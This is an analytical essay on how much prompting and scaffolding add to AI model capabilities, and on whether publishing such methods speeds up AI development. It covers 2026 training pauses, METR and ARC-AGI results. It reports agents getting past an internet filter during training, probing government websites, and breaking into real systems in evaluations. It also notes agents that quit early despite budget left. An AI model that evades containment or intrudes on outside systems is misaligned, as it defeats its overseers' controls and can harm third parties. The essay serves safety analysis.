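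The pauses at AI companies in 2026 drew yet another dividing line. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company had also stopped using its most advanced models in research clusters for any job that could run code or reach the internet through tools. It later restored a more restricted way to run code and assessed the jobs one by one. Such jobs may never change a model's weights, so by three of the four tests much of this work would be elicitation at most.

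OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level of cyber capability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying that as models improve, "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also grow". Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that OpenAI moved resources to safety. OpenAI's new monitoring rules treat training and testing alike, covering all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that the rules add 20% to the computing power this work needs. The company prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to more secure systems, so it was not trying to discourage elicitation as such.

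A second pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), it covered "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for OpenAI's most capable models. The report attributes the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to agents that had probed government websites and says it was the second in three months. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

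Anthropic, whose models had broken into real systems during evaluations, also halted external cyber evaluations that summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

These decisions don't prove that elicitation is capabilities research, even though companies that were worried about their models stopped both. The reasons the companies gave were about containment, and a model could escape during a test even if nothing the testers learned helped anyone build a better model.

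## How much elicitation adds to a model

The size of the effect matters wherever one draws the line between eliciting and building. A prompt that adds a point or two to a test score hardly matters, but one that helps as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would concern anyone worried about acceleration. Published estimates range from almost nothing to factors in the thousands. Much of this variation depends on how well elicited the model already was when measurement began.

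### Turning points into training compute

A compute-equivalent gain expresses an improvement in terms of training compute, so researchers need to know how quickly the score rises with compute. On many tests, each tenfold increase adds roughly the same number of points, at least over part of the range. The gain is then

gain = 10^(points added by the technique ÷ points added by tenfold compute)

Suppose training with ten times the compute would add 10 points to a model's score, and a better prompt adds 7. The prompt's gain is 10^0.7, or about 5, meaning that it helps as much as training with about 5 times the compute. If tenfold compute would add only 5 points on another test, a 7-point improvement there would count as a gain of 10^1.4, or about 25. The same number of points therefore counts as a larger gain on tests where extra training helps less.

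Davidson and colleagues used this method for LATS, an agent that explores possible actions as a branching tree. On a test of questions that require several facts, LATS scored 71, against 32 for a simpler agent. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 had scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 on the same test, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used about ten times as much training compute. The 39 points that LATS added therefore correspond to 10^(39/15), or about 400 times the compute. They call this estimate very uncertain because the curve is based on two models. If the gap between those models had been 20 points, the estimate would have been about 90 times.

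Direct comparisons are safer. If a small model with a technique beats a large one without it, the gain must be at least the ratio of their training compute, whatever the shape of the curve. Most of the paper's main estimates, published in December 2023, are lower bounds of this kind:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
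| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS agent | More than 10 on programming | None | 80 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | More than 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
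| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | More than 3,900 on following instructions, nothing on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5. But a single figure means little, as the last row shows. Fine-tuning on scientific text is another example. By the formula, it was equivalent to using 1,700 times the compute on a test of hard mathematics problems and 5 times on an easier one. When the model also wrote many solutions and submitted the most common answer, the figure for the hard test rose to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues found some of these numbers implausible and suspected that the simple curve doesn't hold that far.

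These estimates rely on results from the papers that introduced each technique, rather than new experiments, and the researchers who wrote those papers had good reason to test their technique where it helps. Each estimate also covers only the model size used in the original paper, but gains can depend on size. Step-by-step prompts, for example, typically help large models more than small ones.

Gains from different techniques also can't simply be multiplied, because the techniques may fix the same mistakes. If a prompt with a gain of 5 and a verifier with a gain of 20 both mainly catch careless arithmetic, using them together will give a gain of much less than 100. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to turn the survey into a trend over time but concluded that the data were insufficient. They prioritized experiments on how techniques combine and on tests of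 dangerous abilities.

### METR's measurements on GPT-4

In a 2024 experiment, METR compared the developer's work with an outsider's on the same tasks, which avoids some of these problems. METR wanted to estimate roughly how large a safety margin testers should leave for later improvements.

METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, none of which it had used while developing its agents. An agent might have to repair a faulty server, copy a simple online game, or keep a program running while another program tried to shut it down. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the weight. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, which METR expected to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed.

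METR first kept the scaffold fixed and changed the model. The scaffold was very simple and let the model run commands and Python code and see the results. The base version of GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023, after more post-training, completed 30%. METR gives the difference as 26 percentage points, presumably because the two figures are rounded.

The team then kept the June model but rewrote the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and organising the model's reasoning. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. These changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%.

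That 8-point gain was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points, so if we treat them as independent, the true gain could plausibly be between zero and 16 points. Even a 16-point gain would be much smaller than the gain from OpenAI's post-training.

METR also found that going from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, with its best scaffold on both, made about as much difference as the post-training had. If that step took ten times the compute, as Davidson and colleagues estimate, METR's own improvements had about the same effect as doubling the training compute (10^(8/26) ≈ 2). This conversion is crude, but the factor is much smaller than most in the table. One likely reason is that METR started from a model OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, whereas many of the techniques in the survey started from much rawer models. METR also hadn't chosen its tasks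 to show off a particular technique.

The comparison may understate what outsiders can add in some ways and overstate it in others. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the model's 5% score was probably too low and the measured effect of post-training too large. METR also chose tasks that it expected to be neither trivial nor impossible for the agents of the day, which can exaggerate differences between them. But it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed training on examples but not reinforcement learning, so somebody with the weights might have gained more. METR expected "substantial headroom" to remain.

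The result supports the commenter's claim that OpenAI's post-training dwarfed METR's elicitation, and it is reassuring for outside groups that write prompts and scaffolds for finished models. It is not reassuring about people who start with an openly available base model, since they can do the post-training too. If elicitation is defined broadly enough to include the developer's post-training, it took GPT-4 from failing nearly all the tasks to completing almost a third, so the result doesn't support the claim that elicitation in general adds little.

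### Greenblatt's ARC-AGI result

Three months later, in June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research got far more out of a finished model than METR had. He reported reaching 50% on a public set of ARC-AGI puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-4o after about six days' work. Each puzzle gives a few worked examples in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The computer scientist François Chollet designed the puzzles to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems, which he thought language models could not really do.

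Greenblatt asked GPT-4o to write a large number of Python programs for each puzzle that might carry out the hidden rule, rather than answer directly. A program that gets the worked examples right is a good candidate for the rule, so the examples serve as an automatic check. GPT-4o then revised programs that had come close, and the system submitted the output of the most promising ones. Because the model read images unreliably, Greenblatt also converted the grids to text, and he wrote long prompts that showed it how to reason about them.

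ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, from the organisation that runs the competition, lists verified scores for his method and for plain GPT-4o:

| System | Public set | Semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Greenblatt's method | 42% | 43% |
| The winning program from 2020 | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, minimal prompting | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompting | 9% | 5% |

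On the semi-private set, the same model scored more than eight times as high with the method as without it.

Whether this was a record depended on which puzzles one counted. The first reports described a jump from 34% to 50% in six days, but they were comparing Greenblatt's score on the public puzzles with a different team's score on the competition's private ones. That team had since reached 39%, and the private puzzles turned out to be harder. A change of puzzles can lower a score considerably, and the 2020 program lost more than half of its score when it moved to the semi-private set. Greenblatt agreed that the sets were not equivalent, though he thought his approach might still be the best on the private one. A critic who had disputed the record later accepted that Greenblatt clearly led the new public leaderboard, but still said the six-day claim was wrong. The competition barred GPT-4o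 because entries had to run without internet access and with limited computing power. According to the critic, Greenblatt thought he had used about 1,000 times as much computing power per puzzle as the 34% team, and had spent $40,000 on access to the model.

The same critic thought Greenblatt, not GPT-4o, had done the hard part. Greenblatt had chosen how to represent the grids, supplied the reasoning in his prompts and written the code that searched through the programs. On this view, the credit belonged to a system that included the model. Greenblatt replied that some of the credit was his, but that the method would be useless with GPT-3, which could hardly write programs. He compared the objection to denying that humans went to the moon on the grounds that humans, culture and organisations did it together.

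Both are right that the part they favour was necessary, so removing one part at a time can't show how much credit each part deserves. How long the scaffold kept its advantage is more useful for judging acceleration. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the best new entries built on existing models scored 53.6% and 47.5% that December. In the same month, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times the compute. OpenAI had trained o3 partly on public ARC-AGI puzzles, so it had help too. Still, Greenblatt's scaffold had put GPT-4o at most roughly six months ahead of where it would otherwise have been on this test.

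He also doubted that the gain would carry over to other tasks. He thought ARC-AGI was a poor measure of progress towards transformative AI because a lot of elicitation could raise the score without helping on realistic work. He expected a general-purpose scaffold to do substantially worse on the puzzles than his did. An engineer building a better office agent could learn from him that sampling many programs and testing them helps, but most of his work was specific to coloured grids.

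### When a better harness makes no difference

By 2026, companies had put far more effort into commercial coding agents than METR had put into its own scaffolds, and people often asked whether METR was therefore underestimating models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this by comparing models' time horizons in both kinds of scaffold. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and looking at the result. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, where one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals before the system carries out the best one.

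Neither commercial product was clearly better than the scaffold it was compared with. METR used bootstrapping, which meant resampling its results at random many times and recalculating the horizons each time. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe in only 14.5%. The second result leans towards METR's scaffold, but neither difference is statistically significant.

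The transcripts suggest that years of product engineering made so little difference because people normally use these products interactively, while METR ran them alone. GPT-5 in Codex would finish by offering to do more, even though there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, it could query a function only a limited number of times, and in several runs it used up most of the queries with a script that failed to print the results.

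METR checked whether its token limit had held the products back. Raising the limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex. The researcher doubted that using it would more than double the time horizon, but a doubling would still be a large effect. In an online discussion, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one participant maintained that OpenAI's later models do better in Codex than elsewhere, and another replied by citing METR's tests. Those tests covered only a few models, so they don't rule out an advantage for later ones.

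### When a harness makes all the difference

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and its score depends on how few actions it takes compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's strongest models that summer, scored 7.8%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that much of the trouble came from the test's official software harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. One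 kept the reasoning, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its explanation is specific enough for others to check.

ARC Prize did so with the next model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports results under both the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and a "Provider Adapter" that uses the memory features OpenAI designed for Astra. In the table, reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

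| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Astra scored higher with its memory intact and no extra reasoning than it did at maximum reasoning effort without intact memory, and it cost less to run. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% as if the new model accounted for the whole difference. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that its own coverage had made this mistake. Under the Standard harness, the new model raised the score by 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Changing Astra's harness added another 37 points. The gain from the harness might have been larger on a harder test, because a score of 99.9% leaves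 almost no room to improve.

ARC Prize now reports both results because they measure different things. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep, and a common harness makes models easier to compare. The Provider Adapter result is the relevant one for what Astra can do in use. Under METR's guidelines, losing the model's reasoning between moves would be a spurious failure, which testers should fix.

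These results don't conflict with METR's, because poor software can easily lose a lot of a model's capability even though it is hard to gain much by improving good software. Claude Code and ReAct were both adequate for the tasks, so swapping them changed little, but the Standard harness lacked something that OpenAI had trained its models to rely on. METR had seen a milder version of this problem in 2024, when two popular open-source agents did worse than its plainest scaffold with the same model.

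A big jump in the score is therefore weak evidence that anybody has advanced AI. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so it learned very little from the change about how to improve its models, though outsiders learned what those models could do. Greenblatt's work was closer to invention, although he started from a prompt that scored 5%.

Models can also build some of the scaffold themselves. In a third harness, Astra could run code. It wrote a program to solve a maze game, added others to handle fights and moving guards, and compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. If models routinely write their own tools like this, a clever scaffold from an outside researcher will matter less, because the model could have written something similar when needed.

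### Agents that stop too soon

General methods produced a larger gain in an experiment in June 2026, though the task was unusual. An agent had to work out what kind of poems a hidden judge scored highly. It wrote a prompt for a second model, which wrote poems for the judge to score. Each score used up part of a fixed budget. Claude Opus 4.6 was both the agent and the judge.

By default, the agents tended to give up early, and they used a smaller share of their budget when it was larger. The experimenters tried adding a prompt with general advice on searching and an assurance that near-perfect scores were possible. They also tried replacing the agent, whenever it submitted an answer, with a fresh copy that received a summary and the earlier results. With both changes, the final score roughly doubled at every budget size. For GPT-5.5, the assurance alone raised the score from 0.133 to 0.412.

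Demanding more effort didn't work. When the software responded to every submission with an instruction to keep working, 13 of 15 runs ended with the agent repeatedly reporting that it had exhausted its options, with more than half the budget left on average. When the software required agents to use 95% of the budget before they could finish, they wasted it scoring the same prompts over and over. An elaborate scaffold with a managing agent and several subordinates didn't improve results either.

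The experimenters concluded that agents are under-elicited by default. That may well be right for long, open-ended tasks, and both the fresh start and the summary are general enough to use elsewhere. But part of the improvement came from truthfully telling the agent that a near-perfect answer existed, which a researcher working on an unsolved problem can't promise. The best methods also made the agent do more thinking per score, so some of the gain came from extra computing power. The tests covered five judges of one kind of writing, which is a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general.

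### How much remains untapped

Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang" whose extent neither OpenAI nor its partners knew (quoted in Willison, 2023). He expected people to find out over the following years. The main dispute in the comments on Alfour's 2025 essay was whether a comparable overhang still exists.

One commenter thought the overhang had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. Companies had used reinforcement learning to bring out most of the easily reached abilities, at least on the kinds of task they trained for. The rest was mostly in messier work, in dangerous specialities such as biological weapons, and in spending much more on each answer. The commenter guessed that paying as much for a model's time as for a human worker's, or far more, might bring results 6 to 12 months ahead of schedule, but would be too expensive to be very practical.

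The estimate is a guess, but Greenblatt's result is consistent with it. He spent heavily on each puzzle and gained a lead of about six months, on a test where an automatic check made extra attempts unusually productive. Without such a check, extra attempts produce more wrong answers along with the right ones, and the lead would probably be shorter. Evaluators' safety margins should still allow for the full 6 to 12 months, because a government or criminal group that wants one dangerous result may spend more than any company would for everyday use.

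The first commenter had argued that GPT-5 had little room for improvement because it already spent a decent amount on each answer, and probably spent it reasonably well. Another commenter objected that a much better method can remain undiscovered even when the current one is reasonably good. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this in one respect, since Astra got better answers for less money with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. But they are not evidence of capability hidden from OpenAI, which already knew about the better method.

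A sceptic who used models for programming saw little overhang of any kind. When models failed on an unfamiliar codebase or a difficult bug, the sceptic wrote, the cause seemed to be shallow thinking, which no scaffold would fix. Alfour thought people still gain a lot from spending an hour learning to write better prompts. He thought the overhang had shrunk in some ways, because people find the easy improvements first, and grown in others as companies raced ahead. The sceptic's and Alfour's observations are compatible. An ordinary user's prompts may be far worse than the best available, even if the best are close to the model's limit. Only the gap between the best prompts and that limit affects how much new elicitation research could add.

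Somebody in the same discussion proposed measuring this by taking the best models from 6, 12 and 18 months ago, applying everything now known about elicitation, and seeing whether they can match today's models. If an 18-month-old model in a modern scaffold did as well as a 12-month-old one did when it was new, its developers had left about six months of progress untapped. The testers would have to exclude fine-tuning on newer models' output, which would give the old model abilities it never had. They would also need new tasks, since people may have written at length about why old scaffolds failed the old tests. The result would be a minimum, because it would count only the techniques found so far. It would also describe only the old models, and applying it to current ones would mean assuming that people will learn as much about using them in the next 18 months as they learned about using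 the old ones in the last 18.

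## Whether publishing elicitation methods speeds up AI development

A published elicitation method can speed up AI development in three ways. Other people can copy it and improve their own agents sooner. Investors can see a new use for AI and put more money into the field. Developers can build the method into training, so that later models use it without being prompted.

Copying is the quickest of these and usually the least lasting. Anyone can paste in a better prompt in an afternoon, but the advantage tends to disappear when a stronger model comes out, as Greenblatt's lead on ARC-AGI did within about six months. Money takes longer to turn into chips and trained staff, but it also speeds up work unrelated to the original method. A method may take years to become part of training, but later models then benefit from it too.

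People can also learn from a description of what went wrong. In August 2023, METR's predecessor reported on agents that had mostly failed its tasks, but gave few details. The blogger TheZvi wrote in *AI #23* (2023) that the failures it did describe looked easy to correct. One agent had got stuck repeating itself, which software can easily detect and interrupt. A competitor could make that fix from the description alone, though anyone who had watched AutoGPT for an hour had probably already seen the same problem. TheZvi wanted more detail because readers couldn't tell how hard the testers had tried, but he also worried about revealing too much about how evaluators work.

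### What investors might add

ChatGPT shows how large the effect on investors can be. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano's early 2023 essay about reinforcement learning from human ratings, one participant thought that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and that together these added about $10 billion of investment in capabilities research. The same participant estimated total AI investment that year at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the addition was 2% to 5% of the total.

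The other participant guessed that an increase of this size might bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. Not releasing ChatGPT at all might have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The first participant answered that this money would go more directly towards AGI than most, and might count for three to five times as much, which would raise the estimate from one or two weeks to between three and ten.

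These numbers are guesses, but they give a sense of scale. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. If a safety team's scaffold attracted a thousandth as much investment as ChatGPT, it would speed up AI development by less than two hours, even using the ten-week figure. Participants also disagreed about whether the excitement came from ChatGPT's training or from its free and convenient chat window, which added nothing to the model.

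The same discussion produced a correction to Christiano's complaint that the accelerations people blame on particular papers and products add up to more than the total variation. When influences are independent, their variances (the squares of their typical sizes) add up, rather than the sizes themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent influences could each account for $10 billion, because √(100 × 10²) = 100. Many products, though not thousands, could therefore have had a large effect.

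### What a day of acceleration costs

Even people who agree that a method has brought AGI a day closer can disagree about the harm. Christiano, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, weighs the lost day against the clawback, the share of it that returns later. Let *r* be that share, and *v* the value of a day at that later time compared with a day now. For each day of acceleration, the net effect, measured in present days, is

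net effect = *rv* − 1

People lose one day now and get back *r* days later, each worth *v* times as much as a day now, so what they get back is worth *rv*. Christiano guesses that *r* is 0.5 for work on language model agents and that *v* is probably about 2, which gives a net effect of zero. AGI arrives half a day sooner, but people trade a day with weak AI systems for half a day with powerful ones, in which they can do as much good.

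He is sympathetic to values of *r* from 0 to 0.9. If *v* stays at 2, the low end gives −1, the loss of the whole day, and the high end gives +0.8. His own range therefore runs from a complete loss to a substantial benefit, and other values of *v* widen it further:

| Share returned (*r*) | *v* = 1 | *v* = 2 | *v* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −1.2 | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
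| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

The guess for *r* depends on how much companies were spending on agents. In 2023, they were investing billions in larger models. If they were putting only millions into agents, there was a large overhang, and making the easy improvements early would reduce it. Christiano also counts the work of fitting agents to particular products, which companies would otherwise have to do later.

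The guess for *v* depends on what people will do with the time. Christiano expects technical researchers to learn more once they can study failures in systems like the ones they fear, and says a later day may often be worth much more than two present days. He also thinks governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. He thought one day of policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and expected the value to double several more times. He considered it implausible that most useful policy research comes from altruists who would do the same amount anyway, because the research had grown and improved.

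A negative *r* means that speeding up one kind of work by a day brings AGI forward by more than a day. Christiano thinks this must be true of some kinds of work, because if every kind sped up by one day, AGI would arrive exactly one day sooner, so *r* must average zero across them. He expects *r* to be positive where investment is low, because those areas can expand easily later, and negative where investment is high. He thinks *r* is above zero for all software progress and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware.

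By that rule, *r* for agents has probably fallen since 2023, because companies have spent so much on them. *v* should also fall toward 1 as dangerous systems get closer, because less time remains in which a day could be worth more than it is now. When *v* reaches 1, acceleration does harm at any *r* below 1. Someone who accepted Christiano's calculation in 2023 could therefore reasonably reject it today.

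Critics also doubted that later progress would slow down as much as Christiano supposed. His example was AI companies buying every available chip. They would get an immediate boost, but the next boost would have to wait for the manufacturer TSMC to make more chips, and the one after that for new factories. TheZvi called this a "modest consideration", because strong demand also encourages manufacturers to build more and better chips. A commenter on Christiano's essay argued similarly that people who practise building agents now will get more out of stronger models later. If practice matters more than using up the easy improvements, *r* is negative for agents too. Christiano had heard the claim that momentum makes acceleration lead to further acceleration, but had not seen anyone set out the case for it. He thought the previous ten years of AI suggested the opposite.

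The returned time also has to come soon enough to help. Another commenter pointed out that the argument assumes the next big jump in capability won't be the fatal one. If it is, the slower progress comes too late, and *r* is effectively zero.

The argument also assumes that someone will eventually make the improvement. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* says that avoiding RLHF would at best create an overhang, and a reader replied that it would be better still if everyone then decided not to rush ahead. If governments paused AI before anyone used up the overhang, holding a method back would have gained the full day. But the unused capability would remain during the pause, which is what Alfour worries about.

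### Whether others would have done it anyway

The calculation gives a value for each day of acceleration but not the number of days a publication causes. That number depends on the publication's counterfactual effect, which the commenter who raised ChaosGPT thought people should settle first.

How much publishing a method speeds up AI development depends on how soon someone else would have found it. Suppose a team publishes a better way for agents to keep notes, and note-keeping accounts for 1% of the field's progress. If companies would have found the method six weeks later, publishing it brings AGI closer by about 1% of 42 days, or ten hours. If nobody would have found it for three years, publishing it brings AGI closer by about 11 days. The team can test the method and estimate the 1%, but it can only guess when someone else would have had the same idea.

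Companies also decide what to build partly by guessing what their competitors will build. If several of them make a dangerous agent because each expects the others to, one company's restraint would have changed nothing, but they could have prevented it by all holding back. The commenter didn't think ChaosGPT was a case like this, because some user was going to build it whatever the large companies did. A scaffold that only a few large companies could afford to run might well be such a case.

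People sometimes treat "someone would have done it anyway" as a complete defence. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that the safety researchers who developed RLHF had either achieved nothing, because others would have developed it anyway, or done harm by advancing capabilities. The reply was that doing things sooner and in a different way matters a great deal, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. By the critic's reasoning, even scaling up language models would make no difference to AGI, since people would have done it for other purposes.

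That reply is right, but a team that counts the benefit of understanding an agent sooner must also count the harm of others building it sooner. If the team discounts the harm because companies would have found the scaffold within a month, it should ask whether they would also have learned and shared the same facts about safety by then. They may not have, because companies have a commercial reason to improve agents and less reason to publish the dangers of those agents.

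### Step-by-step prompting as a test case

Step-by-step prompting is a rare case of a simple prompt that can be traced from its discovery to the training of leading models. According to *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, people at OpenAI discussed the idea before the company trained GPT-3. After the model's release in 2020, outsiders discovered it independently several times within two months. In July, players of AI Dungeon and early users of OpenAI's service noticed that GPT-3 failed most simple multiplication problems, but they could get it to solve them by writing a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. A LessWrong post, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, was another early example, and Janus also wrote about the technique that year.

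Enthusiasts discussed the technique widely, mostly on blogs and social media, but it was slow to reach anyone else. Christiano attributes this to limited access to GPT-3 and to the technique not yet working very well. One commenter on the LessWrong post found the prompts so hard to write that they almost quit several times. According to a disputed story, somebody also kept the idea from spreading for a significant time.

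EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, then rediscovered the technique. Several academic teams did too, using names such as "scratchpad". "Chain of thought" became the standard name after a 2022 paper. That paper built on GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, as freeCodeCamp's *AI Paper Review* explains.

Even then, the effect on the leading products was hard to see. After ChatGPT came out, a sceptic asked what anyone had gained by training models to reason this way, since it wasn't part of ChatGPT or the programming models Codex and AlphaCode. There was a much better answer in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Later, models that companies did not sell as reasoning models began to do this too. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, an online bibliography, lists a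 2025 analysis by Maini of why such models had started "thinking out loud" and what this reveals about how companies train them.

The critic of selective acceleration cites this history as a warning that a harmless-looking prompt led to reasoning models. The resemblance is close, since o1 reasons step by step by default, which AI Dungeon players had to prompt GPT-3 to do. But this doesn't show that *publishing* the prompt led to o1. OpenAI built o1 and, if Christiano is right, had the idea before any outsider could try GPT-3. OpenAI also needed a much stronger model to start from and a way to reward correct reasoning on a large scale. Publication may have helped OpenAI's competitors more, though the release of o1 also showed them that the approach worked.

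The opposite claim, that somebody was bound to find the prompt, has better evidence. Several people found it almost at once with only access to the model, so a user who had kept it private in 2020 would probably have delayed the discovery by weeks at most.

But the chain-of-thought paper came about a year and a half after gamers discovered the prompt, and o1 came more than four years after. Showing convincingly that the method worked could have sped up development during that time. So the academics who measured it on standard tests may have done more to accelerate AI than the gamers who discovered it. A safety group that carefully measures how much a known trick helps is in the same position as those academics.

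A cautious researcher who found a way to get GPT-3 to multiply in 2020 would have badly underestimated what it might lead to, but would have been right to think that one person keeping the method private would make little difference. The same underestimate would do more harm if only one team was likely to find the method.

### Benchmarks compared with scaffolds

A safety group's test may speed up AI development more than the scaffold used to run it. In an online discussion, a researcher testing whether models could do science worried about speeding up AI in this way. Ordinary few-shot prompts and fine-tuning seemed acceptable to the researcher, but repeatedly improving the scaffold felt too close to making models better at science, which the researcher didn't want to do and especially didn't want to publish.

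A commenter replied that publishing the benchmark, or good results on it, would advance capabilities much more than publishing a simple scaffold. Developers can use a hard test of meaningful work to measure their progress, and a good result shows the whole field which approach to copy. The commenter thought a scaffold would do significant harm only if the team was extraordinarily good at designing scaffolds and put far too much effort into them.

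The commenter cited Sakana AI, a company that had used language models to carry out scientific research from start to finish. The commenter argued that the company's exact scaffold mattered less than everyone now knowing that models could do this at all, even if only somewhat. The commenter also cited OpenAI's results on ARC-AGI and on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and thought these results had largely confirmed OpenAI's decision to spend more computing power on each answer and would lead doubters elsewhere to change their strategy.

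The second example depends on OpenAI's results as well as on the tests. A benchmark that every model fails attracts few investors, even if engineers find it useful. The commenter also recognised that a public benchmark's effect depends largely on whether the large companies already have private tests of the same quality. If they do, a public one adds little to their own measurements, though competitors still learn from a high score on it. The commenter was unsure whether such benchmarks do more harm than good. The researcher conceded that the commenter might be right, but distrusted any argument broad enough to rule out all testing.

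There is some evidence that developers work towards outside tests. OpenAI trained o3 partly on public ARC-AGI puzzles, and it later published the settings that tripled its score on ARC-AGI-3. These cases show that a benchmark can attract a leading company's attention, but not that the attention made AI more capable in general. Training on one kind of puzzle may improve little besides the score, and the settings were already in OpenAI's products. ARC Prize also encourages competition with prizes and a public leaderboard, which a group testing for dangerous abilities doesn't need. There is much less public evidence that companies train towards safety groups' tests.

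The evidence that AI developers adopt outside scaffolds is also thin. One commenter had the impression that Anthropic trained its models to use Cursor's tools, but Cursor is a commercial product with many users. Christiano points out that AutoGPT and LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, became popular before they worked in practice, and that people had independently developed similar tools several times. He expects patient work on particular products to matter more than general inventions of this kind. Step-by-step prompting is an important exception to that expectation.

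If the commenter is right about benchmarks, an evaluator that publishes its scores but keeps its scaffold secret is withholding the less influential part. But Christiano wants legislators to see the scores, so withholding them would remove much of the benefit along with the harm. Keeping the test tasks private sacrifices less of that benefit. Developers then can't train on the tasks directly, but the public and investors still learn how well the models did.

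## How safety groups decide what to publish and fund

A group that has tested a model can publish its scores, its tasks, its transcripts or its scaffold, and each of these tells agent builders something different. ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, had to choose in the summer of 2023. It had given agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 12 computer tasks, which ranged from looking something up on Wikipedia to stealing a student's login details with a fake email. (The testers intercepted the emails and played the student.)

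### What ARC Evals held back

ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* explains that the team removed the full transcripts from its report, along with its more detailed account of what the agents did well and badly. The team also left out the agents' design, as Christiano noted in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*.

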